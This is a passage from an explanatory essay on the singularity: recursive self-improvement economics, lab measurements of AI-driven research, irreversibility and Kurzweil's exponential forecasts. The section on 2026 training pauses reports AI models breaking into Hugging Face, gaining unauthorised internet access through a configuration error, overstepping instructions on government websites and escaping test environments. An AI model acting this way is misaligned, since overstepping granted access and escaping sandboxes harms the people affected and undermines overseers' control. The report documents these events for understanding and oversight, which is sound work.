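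### Chalmers and Thorstad on diminishing returns

Philosophers have debated much the same question, mostly without equations. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, David Chalmers (2010) turned Good's remarks about an intelligence explosion into an argument with explicit premises. He argued that people will probably build AI of human-level intelligence and then, by improving the same methods, AI somewhat more intelligent than they are. His argument that AI could go far beyond the human level relies on a "proportionality thesis" that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each system can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence would be more than ten times its original level after 25 generations.

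Chalmers defended the thesis with the example of the mathematician Alan Turing. He thought the difference in ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing could design a computer while an average person could design nothing of importance. If anything, this would mean the gains grow from one generation to the next.

A constant percentage gain per generation corresponds to r = 1 if time is measured in generations. Growth in calendar time depends on how long each generation takes, which the proportionality thesis doesn't specify. If each generation takes equally long, growth is exponential. If faster thinking shortens each generation in proportion, as in Solomonoff's example, r is 2. AI will eventually pass any given level if the gains satisfy the boundlessness condition, so Chalmers's conclusion doesn't require infinity.

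David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, objected that research usually brings diminishing returns. One of his examples was Moore's law. Chip density kept doubling at a steady pace, but this took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, according to the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Thorstad also expected bottlenecks, since one step that can't speed up can hold back the whole process. On this view, we can learn little from Turing's example, because gains available near the human level may not be available far above it.

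Thorstad's argument requires r to be below 1 in the growth equation. Diminishing returns, represented by β in Jones's model, aren't enough to establish this, because once AI does the research, r falls below 1 only if β is greater than λ. Moore's law counts against Thorstad. Chip density grew by about 35% a year and research effort by about 7%, which puts λ/β at roughly 5. If the number of AI researchers had grown as fast as chip density, growth would have accelerated even though ideas were getting harder to find. The ratio was lower in most of the other fields that Bloom and colleagues studied, so the example doesn't prove that AI research would accelerate.

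*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the related point that progress can speed up in calendar time even while each improvement takes more work. More people can work in parallel, and shared methods save them from repeating others' work. Progress accelerates if these advantages outweigh the extra effort.

Bottlenecks are the better argument for Thorstad's position, because they weaken the connection between more AI labour and faster research. But even with r below 1, A can grow without a ceiling, as the table of growth curves shows, though large gains come slowly. For growth to have a ceiling, the gains would have to shrink faster. If one generation brought a gain of 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on, intelligence would never rise more than about 21% above its starting level.

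So Chalmers and Thorstad could both be right about their examples. Settling their disagreement would require measuring λ, β and the generation time in AI research, and neither example provides those measurements.

### How strong the loop is now

Public benchmarks are of limited help in measuring the loop. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains that they show what AI systems can do but not how much those systems speed up AI development. The evidence for that speedup comes from inside AI companies.

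*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) combines such evidence in an economic model to examine whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. The model's "total elasticity" is in effect the exponent r, measured at a single moment, and acceleration sustains itself if this elasticity is above 1.

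An equivalent test is whether the product of three numbers is above 1. The first is the return to research, which corresponds to λ/β in Jones's model. Cunningham and colleagues estimated it at 1, since both the efficiency of AI algorithms and the inputs to research had been roughly tripling every year. The second is the effect of more efficient algorithms on AI capabilities, which they estimated at 6.5 on a scale derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The third is the effect of more capable AI on research, for which they found almost no direct evidence. It would have to exceed 1/6.5, which means each additional point on the index would have to make AI research more than about 15% more productive.

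Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the actual figure from two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which would make the loop about 60% as strong as it needs to be. Cunningham and colleagues thought the fourfold gain was very likely an overestimate, but they also thought the gain per point was rising, and they didn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

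The result is so sensitive to the inputs that plausible values put the loop on either side of the threshold, and it is hard to be confident which side is right. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, surveyed technical workers, who reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Those figures imply only 2% to 4% per point, so the loop would need to be 3.5 to 7 times as strong to reach the threshold. But one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year. That would roughly double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7%, which the 9% figure exceeds.

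Ramez Naam was more sceptical in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimating that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. That range overlaps with the one implied by METR's survey, so part of his disagreement with Cunningham and colleagues may be over how much weight to give the fourfold gain. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Naam argued that OpenAI's data showed AI could automate only short pieces of the research process, and that diminishing returns meant faster progress would need exponentially more computing power and money. He also saw no sign in September 2026 that AI progress was accelerating.

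The same article describes work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that progress had accelerated but that each unit of it cost more than the last. In contrast, it quotes Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple addition to solving famous problems within a few years. His comparison is a reason to expect r to rise, but it does not measure r.

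Even a loop that passes the threshold might not stay above it. If two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them, making that process infinitely efficient would only halve the total cost. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", a burst of acceleration that ends when the unimproved part becomes the bottleneck. They also thought acceleration might be limited to tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as optimizing software, and might do much less for the wider economy.

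Money could strengthen the loop. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which lead to better AI. These economic loops add to the research loop, so together they could pass the threshold even if no single loop did. Cunningham and colleagues left the economic loops out of their estimate, partly because they expected those loops to be slower.

### What the companies have measured

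In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the index's scale, which the research group Epoch AI developed. It runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and none of the measured work was at AL5.

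Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledged that no standard method exists for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

Claude's share of the work also doesn't directly measure how much faster research goes. If Claude finished its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Claude's help with the remaining work would increase that gain, and any work it did that nobody would otherwise have done would reduce it. In September, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress, so the rapid rise in the index had not yet brought a comparable rise in speed.

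Newer evidence suggests a larger effect. METR used confidential data to examine Anthropic's research and published its findings on 5 November. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reported that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast on certain tasks as in previous years, and that AI could account for about 80% of the acceleration. Noahpinion quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but as calling the 80% figure a guess. Woodhouse wrote in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that Anthropic had acknowledged its pace could be twice that of 2024–2025. This evidence weakens Naam's point that there was no sign of acceleration.

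METR is outside Anthropic, but its assessment is not wholly independent of the company. Noahpinion notes that METR relied on Anthropic's index of AI capability. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about how to interpret that evidence. The table shows who produced this figure and others, including several that Cunningham and colleagues collected.

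| Quantity | Value | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| AI research that Claude leads | 26% in August 2026 | Anthropic |
| Productivity of Anthropic's staff with Claude | About 4 times as high | Anthropic, from staff estimates |
| Code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic | Up about 8-fold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic |
| Research decisions on which Claude beat human researchers | 64% in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025 | Anthropic |
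| Share of research computing used for internal coding | Up 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 | OpenAI |
| Productivity of technical workers with AI | 1.4 to 2 times as high | METR, from workers' estimates |
| Pace of improvement in Anthropic's models | About twice as fast as in previous years | METR, with Anthropic's data and index |

Even if the pace has doubled, r may not be above 1. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without it would be 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. A one-time speed-up of that size is compatible with any value of r. Anthropic's staff and computing power were also growing, and a self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue even if that growth stopped. A further doubling with constant staff and computing power would be much stronger evidence that AI progress had become self-sustaining.

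## What makes a technological change irreversible

Faster AI research would meet only one of the definition's two conditions. The change must also persist after its causes are gone, which could happen for several different reasons.

### Three senses of the word

A change is physically irreversible if no action could undo it, as with the extinction of a species. It is economically irreversible if people could undo it, but only with losses that nobody will accept. Factories could stop making synthetic nitrogen fertiliser, for example, but by common estimates nearly half the world's people eat food that farmers could not grow without it. A change is politically irreversible if the people who could once have undone it have lost the power or the wish to do so, as when a king has handed his army to a parliament and can't get it back just by changing his mind.

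Very few technological changes are physically irreversible, since people can dismantle machines and burn books. Arguments about the singularity therefore mostly concern how hard a change would be to reverse and who has the power to reverse it, even when writers phrase them as if reversal were impossible. Reversal can become easier and power can change hands, so this kind of irreversibility may not last. Loss of control, which seemed a poor third condition for the definition, belongs here as one way a change can become permanent.

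### How feedback can make a change stick

A system shows hysteresis if reversing the condition that changed it does not take it back along the same path. Shallow lakes are a standard example. Phosphorus from farms can turn clear water murky, and the murky water then shades out the plants that kept the lake clear. Cutting phosphorus back to the level at which the lake turned murky is often not enough to clear it again.

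A short equation has the same property:

x' = r + x − x³

Here x is the state of the system, x' is its rate of change, and r is an outside condition that someone can raise or lower. (In the growth equation, r was an exponent.) The term x is the feedback, since a higher x makes x rise faster. The term −x³ limits this feedback when x is large.

The system settles where x' is zero, which means r = x³ − x. When r is 0, it can settle at −1 or 1. It could also balance at 0, but the slightest push would send it to one of the other two.

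Suppose x starts at −1 and r rises slowly from 0. The lower resting point moves up to about −0.58 and disappears when r passes 0.385. The state x then jumps to the only resting point left, at about 1.15. Lowering r back to 0.385, or even to 0, does not bring x back. It drops only when r falls below −0.385, going from about 0.58 to −1.15.

| r | x while r rises | x while r falls |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.19 | −1.19 |
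| −0.3 | −1.13 | 0.79 |
| 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 1.19 |

Without the feedback term, the equation is x' = r − x³. It has one resting point for each r, the cube root of r, so x returns to its earlier value when r does. If the feedback is ax instead of x, with a above zero, the two thresholds are at r = ±2(a/3)^(3/2), or about ±0.14 for a = 0.5 and ±1.09 for a = 2. Stronger feedback therefore makes the change harder to reverse.

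In this system, self-reinforcement causes the irreversibility. The two conditions of the definition remain separate, but evidence for one can be evidence for the other. But the feedback has to be strong enough. If a drag of −x also acted on the system, feedback of 0.5x would leave a net −0.5x, and the hysteresis would vanish.

How permanent the change is also depends on how far r can fall. If r were a number of factories, it could not go below zero, and x would never return.

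### Knowledge and copies

The simplest argument for permanence is that people cannot unlearn what they know. South Africa dismantled its six nuclear weapons around 1990, but its engineers still knew how to build them.

People can lose a technology when those who know it leave or die, because written instructions rarely contain everything that a skilled worker knows. In the 1980s the United States made a classified material, code-named Fogbank, for its nuclear warheads. When it needed more around 2000, few records remained and most of the experts had left. Engineers took years to make it again, partly because nobody had known that the original process depended on an impurity. In the 1820s an epidemic among the Inuit of north-west Greenland killed many of the older people who knew how to build kayaks and bows. The community went without both for about forty years, until Inuit from Baffin Island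 arrived and taught them again.

A trained AI model is harder to lose. Its weights, the numbers that training produces, are a complete record of it, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without knowing how to build one. In July 2025, Altman postponed OpenAI's release of an open model to allow more time for safety tests, because nobody can recall weights once they are out, he explained, according to Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*, a Greek report. On the day he announced the delay, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model.

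Even publishing a model's weights is not physically irreversible, since people could delete every copy, but in practice nobody could find them all or be sure of having done so. Governments could still restrict the use of a large model, because it needs expensive hardware, and most users will abandon it once a better one appears. The copies guarantee that the model's level of ability stays available, but they don't guarantee that anyone will improve on it.

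### Increasing returns and lock-in

A technology has increasing returns if it becomes more useful as more people adopt it. The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how this can lock a market into one of two rival technologies, A and B. Suppose buyers arrive in random order, and half of them value A 10 units more than B, while the other half value B 10 units more than A. Each purchase of a technology makes it worth 1 unit more to every later buyer.

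At first people buy what they prefer, and the lead varies by chance. Once A is 11 buyers ahead, even people who prefer B choose A, and so does everyone after them. With these numbers, one technology locks in after 121 buyers on average. Small chance events determine which one, and Arthur concluded that the winner need not be the better technology in the long run. By the time A is 1,000 buyers ahead, someone who prefers B would need more than 990 units of compensation to choose B. In this model, lock-in is economic irreversibility, and the compensation needed to overcome it rises as adoption spreads.

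The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that it had persisted even though a layout by August Dvorak was faster. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the evidence for Dvorak's layout was poor, and that some of it came from tests associated with Dvorak himself. If they are right, typists keep QWERTY because they would gain little by switching, not because they are stuck with an inferior keyboard. That would weaken David's argument that markets can settle on an inferior technology more than the case for permanence, since QWERTY persists on either account.

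Even a strong lock-in depends partly on whether anyone can coordinate a way out. No driver can safely change sides of the road alone, but on 3 September 1967 Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. The government made everyone switch at once, so nobody had to take the risk of switching first.

### Competition

Competition can deter people from stopping work on a technology even when they would like to. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers. In the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

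If stopping is both "infeasible" and "undesirable", people can't stop and don't want to, which makes the change politically irreversible. Neither claim is absolute. Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, and he wants the industry to slow down. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Anthropic's own racing pushes others to race. If so, the pressure that makes stopping infeasible comes partly from the companies that complain about it, and an agreement among them could reduce it.

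Agreements of this kind have worked before. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and they restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so continuing to use the chemicals became a competitive disadvantage. The 1972 ban on biological weapons was less successful, because the Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its programme. AI may be closer to this second case, in which cheating was easy to hide and potentially valuable.

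Competition can also end the use of a technology. British Airways and Air France retired Concorde, their supersonic airliner, in 2003 because most passengers preferred cheaper flights, even if they were slower.

### Dependence

People may also lose the ability to live without a new system. Sandberg described how this happens in a metasystem transition, the cyberneticist Valentin Turchin's term for separate systems joining into a larger one. Control over the parts is rudimentary at first. The parts then specialise, control becomes more effective, and the parts often can't survive alone. For example, mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy, descend from free-living bacteria. Human mitochondria retain only 37 genes and rely on the cell's nucleus for nearly everything else they need.

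A society can more easily end its dependence on a technology when it has a substitute and plenty of time. Nuclear reactors supplied about 30% of Germany's electricity in 2000, and the country closed the last of them in 2023. Germany no longer depends on its reactors, though it still depends on electricity.

Dependence on AI could remove both the ability and the wish to reverse the change. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) cited reporting that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority safely to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. Others strongly dispute that view, and Amodei rejected the idea that people should surrender free will to AI. OpenAI's November 2026 essay *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit would help keep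 the change reversible if someone could measure the gap in capability and enforce the limit.

### What the companies stopped in 2026

In 2026, AI companies tested whether they could interrupt their own work. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it planned to release. The pause lasted two weeks, and some of OpenAI's research continued during it.

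OpenAI paused training a second time in September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul, discloses flaw* (2026) reported that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Norwegian report *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, from Teknisk Ukeblad, instead linked the pause to agents that had overstepped their instructions on US government websites. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) noted that OpenAI's security upgrades after the Hugging Face attack had not been enough.

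Both pauses have ended. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* dates the restart to 1 October, after OpenAI had used teams of AI agents to try to break out of its test environments and had repaired the weaknesses they found. In a separate review, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found further flaws. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI expects to need more pauses, according to Teknisk Ukeblad.

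In early December, Anthropic was still delaying its next model's pretraining, the long first stage that gives a model its basic abilities. The company had postponed it by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reported that smaller-scale research was continuing and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its security by January. One aim was to protect the weights from theft, which would be as hard to undo as publishing them.

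One commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and moved on to the next stage of work. Another thought that faking a pause so publicly would invite a whistleblower. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right.

These decisions show that people can still stop important parts of the research loop. They are weaker evidence about irreversibility, because halting growth does not reverse it, and OpenAI's existing models lost none of their abilities during the 11 days. The pauses were also short, though Amodei considers six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lotz noted that both companies acknowledged the competitive disadvantage, but neither has yet shown that it would continue a pause if that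 meant losing its place among the leaders.

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model in research on more capable ones. Amodei wants a law requiring a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Any fixed wait sets a minimum generation time, so a loop that obeyed it could never reach infinity in finite time. The loop could run at most 26 times a year with a 14-day wait, and at most four times with a 90-day wait. But Diario TI described Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, and the company could drop the wait at any time.

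### How anyone could tell

The direct test of irreversibility is to restore the old conditions and see whether the old state returns. An AI company could take AI tools away from some of its research teams for several months. If their output fell to what it had been before the tools arrived, the speed-up would be reversible in those teams. If it fell much lower and stayed there, perhaps because staff had lost skills or the code had grown too complicated for people to maintain, going back would have become difficult. The clearest sign of political irreversibility would be if people with the legal authority to shut a system down tried hard to do so and failed.

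A change may be reversible even if one attempt to reverse it fails. In the hysteresis equation, lowering r from 0.5 to 0 leaves x at 1, which might look permanent to anyone who had never tried a negative r. The experiment would show only that the change had become harder to undo.

Even in the equation, it is hard to tell by watching a change when it becomes irreversible. Suppose x is at −1 and someone raises r from 0 to 0.386, just past the threshold, and holds it there. x takes nearly 70 units of time to reach −0.3, then only about 3 more to reach 1. Resetting r to 0 returns x to −1 only if it is done before x passes 0. After that, x settles at 1 even if r is reset. But x moves smoothly through 0, so nothing in its movement marks the point of no return. Someone who knew the equation could calculate that point, but nobody has such an equation for AI and society.

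Slower recovery from small disturbances may give some warning before the threshold. When r is 0.38, x recovers about ten times as slowly as when r is 0. A rough equivalent for a company is the time its staff need to return to normal output when their AI tools fail. If recovery took longer with each outage, the company would probably be losing its ability to work without the tools.

A single successful reversal disproves the claim that a technological change is irreversible, but decades without one don't prove it, since they may mean only that nobody tried. Testing the claim could also be dangerous. A society that depended on AI for food or medicine would risk lives by switching it off to see whether the change could be reversed.

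## Arguing from exponential trends such as Moore's law

People were arguing for a singularity from trends in computing long before anyone could measure the feedback loop in AI research. Computers had improved at a fairly steady percentage rate for decades, so anyone could extend the trend to predict when they would reach a given level. This argument needs a reason to expect the trend to continue and a reason to expect something special to happen at that level.

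### What Moore observed

Moore's law began as an observation about cost. Gordon Moore (1965), then head of research at the chip company Fairchild Semiconductor, explained in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* that adding components to a simple chip makes each one cheaper, because they share the same silicon and packaging. Beyond some number of components, so many chips are defective that the cost per component rises again. The number with the lowest cost per component was about 50 in 1965 and had been roughly doubling every year. Moore saw no reason to expect this rate to change much for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975.

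According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew his line through five points from 1959 to 1964. He extended the trend over a period about twice as long as the one he had observed.

Ten years later, Moore (1975) broke the growth down into its causes in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*. He calculated that yearly doubling had raised the complexity of chips about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, or 640 together. The remaining factor of about 100 came from "device and circuit cleverness", which mostly meant wasting less of the chip's surface. Little waste remained, so Moore expected at most another factor of four from cleverness. He predicted that growth would slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the 1970s.

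His own figures support the new rate. Larger chips and finer lines had produced a 640-fold increase in 16 years, a doubling about every 1.7 years. Over ten years, the number of components grows by a factor of 1,024 at the old rate but only 32 at the new one.

Neither paper mentions 18 months, the doubling time that Felten gave in his post for Princeton CITP. Moore said he had never given that figure, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed*. Mollick (2006) found it curious that people praised the law as the one stable measure in a changing industry when Moore had halved its rate after ten years.

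### What is still doubling

Intel's *Press Kit* defines Moore's law as a doubling of the transistors on a chip every two years "with minimal rise in cost". The transistor count is still growing at nearly that rate if one counts everything in a package. Nvidia's leading AI chip had 54 billion transistors in 2020, and its 2026 successor, Rubin, has 336 billion, a doubling about every 2.3 years. But Rubin joins two large pieces of silicon, and Moore was writing about single pieces. The number of transistors on each piece has doubled only about every 3.7 years.

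By several industry estimates, the cost per transistor has hardly fallen since the early 2010s, because each new generation of chips needs much more expensive factories. Manufacturers can still put more transistors in a product, but doing so increasingly raises its price.

Arguments about the singularity usually rely on a different quantity, how much computation a dollar buys. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI estimated in 2022 that this had doubled about every two and a half years for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI. Measures of more recent progress depend on which kind of calculation is counted. Nvidia's top gaming card of 2022 cost $1,599 at launch and could do about 83 trillion calculations per second on 32-bit numbers. Its 2025 successor cost $1,999 and could do about 105 trillion, so calculations per dollar barely changed. The newer card is much better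 at AI work, largely because it can also calculate with less precise 4-bit numbers, which are often good enough for running a neural network.

### Kurzweil's argument for 2045

Kurzweil regarded Moore's law as one chapter in a longer story. His argument for a singularity has four parts:

1. The computation that a dollar buys grows at least exponentially, and continues to do so when one technology replaces another.
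2. It will therefore pass the amount of computation that a human brain performs, and later the amount that all human brains perform.
3. Machines with that much computation will have intelligence to match.
4. By 2045 machine intelligence will exceed all of today's human intelligence by so much that human life will change profoundly, and this will be the singularity.

The evidence for the first premise is a graph in Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) of the calculations per second that $1,000 bought on 49 machines, from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. The doubling time fell from three years in 1910–1950 to two years in 1950–1966 and about one year by 2001. Each technology followed an S-curve, but a new one took over as the old one levelled off. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional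 circuits to continue the trend.

He explained the trend with a feedback loop. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys. Better computers help engineers learn how to build better ones, so Kurzweil assumed that V grows in proportion to itself. This is the growth equation with r = 1, and it gives an exponential. He then added that spending on computers, N, also grows exponentially. The equation becomes V' = kNV, in which the growth rate kN itself grows exponentially, and the result is a double exponential. (The simplified formula in the essay is actually something slower. It has the form (C^(at))^(bt), which equals C^(abt²), so its growth rate rises only in a straight line. The formula that Kurzweil fitted to his data is a true double exponential.)

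The model assumes that improvements never get harder to find, which would mean setting β to zero in Jones's model. But sustaining Moore's law took more and more researchers. Past growth could have come from the feedback loop, larger research budgets or both, and a graph of prices doesn't show which.

Critics also questioned how Kurzweil chose his data. When the computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether he had picked points that fitted his curve, Kurzweil replied that adding more machines made the trend clearer, and asked whether anyone believed that a calculator from 1901 offered better value than a computer from 2001. This is a good answer for computers, but *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, on the forum LessWrong, objects that Kurzweil left out the many technologies that don't follow his law. Airliners, for example, fly no faster today than they did in the 1960s.

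Kurzweil argued that the trend is reliable even though individual projects are not. He wrote that nobody can predict the path of one molecule in a gas, but we can predict the behaviour of the whole gas very well using the laws of thermodynamics. The comparison is weaker for chip companies because they are far fewer and less independent than molecules. Only three companies now make the most advanced processors, and the industry planned its progress together for decades. Nordmann (2008) pointed out in *Singular Simplicity* that Moore's law succeeded partly because manufacturers adopted it as a road map and spent vast sums to keep up with it. This explains why exponential growth was so steady, but it also means that the trend depended on planning and spending that a new technology won't automatically have.

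Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of science, was especially critical of people who extended the curve to other fields. His example was the brain-machine interface, through which people could send a computer 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 by 2006. Enthusiasts calculated that the method would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that they were ignoring the great concentration it took to send each bit. The enthusiasts' forecast was too early, but it was closer than Nordmann's dismissal suggests. By 2023, brain implants that decode attempted speech let two paralysed volunteers produce 62 and 78 words a minute, up to about half the speed of ordinary conversation.

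Kurzweil's 2001 formula gives about 5 × 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2025. At its launch price, Nvidia's 2025 gaming card provides about a thousandth of that per $1,000 in 32-bit calculations, and about a sixtieth in 4-bit ones. The 4-bit comparison is fairer, since Kurzweil assumed that later machines would specialise in simple neural-network arithmetic. Computing was about five years behind his schedule by the 4-bit measure and about nine by the 32-bit one. It has still improved enormously since 2001, but the doubling time has not kept shrinking as he expected.

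### From computation to intelligence

The computing speed that machines have to reach comes from an estimate of the brain's speed, which doesn't depend on computer prices. In 2001 Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. In his questions and answers on *The Singularity Is Near*, he put the figure at 10^16 and mentioned estimates 100 times lower.

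He argued that even large errors in this number would matter little, since computing would improve by a factor of 100 in only about six years. That is correct on his curve, but at one doubling every two and a half years, the same improvement takes almost 17 years. Errors in the threshold therefore matter little only if computing improves as fast as he expected.

It is also uncertain what would happen at the threshold. Japan's K computer passed 10^16 calculations per second in 2011 but was far less intelligent than a person. Kurzweil had anticipated this objection. He called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and expected the software to come from scanning the brain and copying its methods. In *The Singularity Is Near* he argued that brain scans and brain models were also improving exponentially. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, found in *Kurzweil, The Singularity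 is Near* (2015) that he had not shown the software would arrive in time, since it might progress quickly and still arrive long after the hardware.

Brain scans contributed little to today's AI. Developers instead trained neural networks on huge amounts of text and other data, and found that larger networks with more computation generally performed better. This finding gives the third premise more support than it had in 2005, but it comes from experiments with AI models, not from the price of computation. Better algorithms and more data also improved performance, so intelligence doesn't follow from computation alone.

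The date of 2045 depends on another threshold. AI Impacts reconstructed the calculation from the book. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10^17 calculations per second, and the world would spend about $1 trillion a year on computers. One year's new machines would then do 10^26 calculations per second, as many as all living human brains. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second, so a year's new machines would do a billion times as many as all human brains. Kurzweil placed the singularity at this later threshold.

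AI Impacts saw no clear reason for choosing a factor of a billion if machines equal to the whole of humanity would not be enough to transform human life in the early 2030s. The calculation also counts only the machines built in one year, instead of all those in use, though AI Impacts thought this made little difference in practice.

The growth rate affects the date more. Going from 10^17 to 10^26 takes about 30 doublings, or one about every five months over roughly 13 years. Kurzweil's questions and answers give a doubling time of about a year for information technology, which would move the date from 2045 to the early 2060s. A doubling time of two and a half years would move it past 2100.

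Kurzweil has kept the 2045 date in his later work but describes the event differently. In a more recent book, according to its publisher's summary, people will connect their brains directly to AI by 2045 and enhance their intelligence "a millionfold". A millionfold gain for each person differs from a billion times the intelligence of humanity, so each version would need its own calculation to arrive at the same year.

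Even if computing power reached the required level on time, the change might not be self-reinforcing or irreversible. People might still be needed to improve the machines, and might still be able to manage without them.

### Why an exponential has no knee

In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that information technology was beginning to reach the "knee of the curve". On any exponential curve, the position of the knee depends on the scale of the graph, so it doesn't fix a date, even though finding it seems to require no threshold.

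Suppose a quantity doubles every year, so that it equals 2^t in year t. Ten years later it equals 2^(t+10), which is 1,024 × 2^t. Moving along the curve by ten years therefore has the same effect as multiplying every value by 1,024. Without numbers on the axes, a graph of any ten-year piece of the curve would look the same whichever decade it came from.

The knee of an exponential curve, the point where it seems to take off, depends on where the graph ends. Suppose the knee is where the curve reaches a tenth of the height of the graph. With yearly doubling, this always happens about 3.3 years before the right-hand edge, because 2^3.3 is about 10. A graph that ends in 2010 has its knee in late 2006, and one that ends in 2045 has it in late 2041.

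To get a date from an exponential, one needs a starting level, a target level and a doubling time:

time to target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ starting level)

Data can give the starting level and, while the trend lasts, the doubling time, but the target level has to come from an argument about what will happen when the quantity reaches it.

Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, gave the knee a more definite meaning in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*. He argued that all natural growth that looks exponential eventually turns out to follow an S-curve. The knee could then be roughly the point where the S-curve begins to fall below the exponential it first resembled. He concluded that growth could continue by only about another factor of ten after that point.

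The factor of ten follows from the formula for a logistic curve. When the curve has reached some fraction of its ceiling, it lies below the original exponential by that same fraction. At a tenth of its ceiling, it is 10% below the exponential, which is about when people might notice, and it can still grow tenfold. If the data were good enough to reveal a 1% shortfall, people would notice when the curve could still grow a hundredfold.

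Modis's reasoning can therefore be used to estimate a limit on further growth only once a slowdown is visible. If the data still fit an exponential, the ceiling could be a thousand or a billion times the present level. Modis thought the slowdown had already started in some important trends, such as US economic output. Whether every exponential must eventually level off is a separate question about physical limits.

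### The same history on two curves

Modis and Kurzweil also disagreed about history as a whole. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil plotted milestones from the origin of life to modern computers, using 15 lists by various people and institutions. The gaps between milestones grew shorter toward the present. He took this as evidence that progress had been accelerating for billions of years.

Modis had published a similar collection of milestones in 2002, which Kurzweil also used. Modis treated the milestones as equally important, so he took a short gap between them to mean rapid change. He fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve to his 13 lists and preferred the logistic, in which the rate of change had already peaked. In Sandberg's classification, Modis's singularity is an inflexion point and Kurzweil's is accelerating change.

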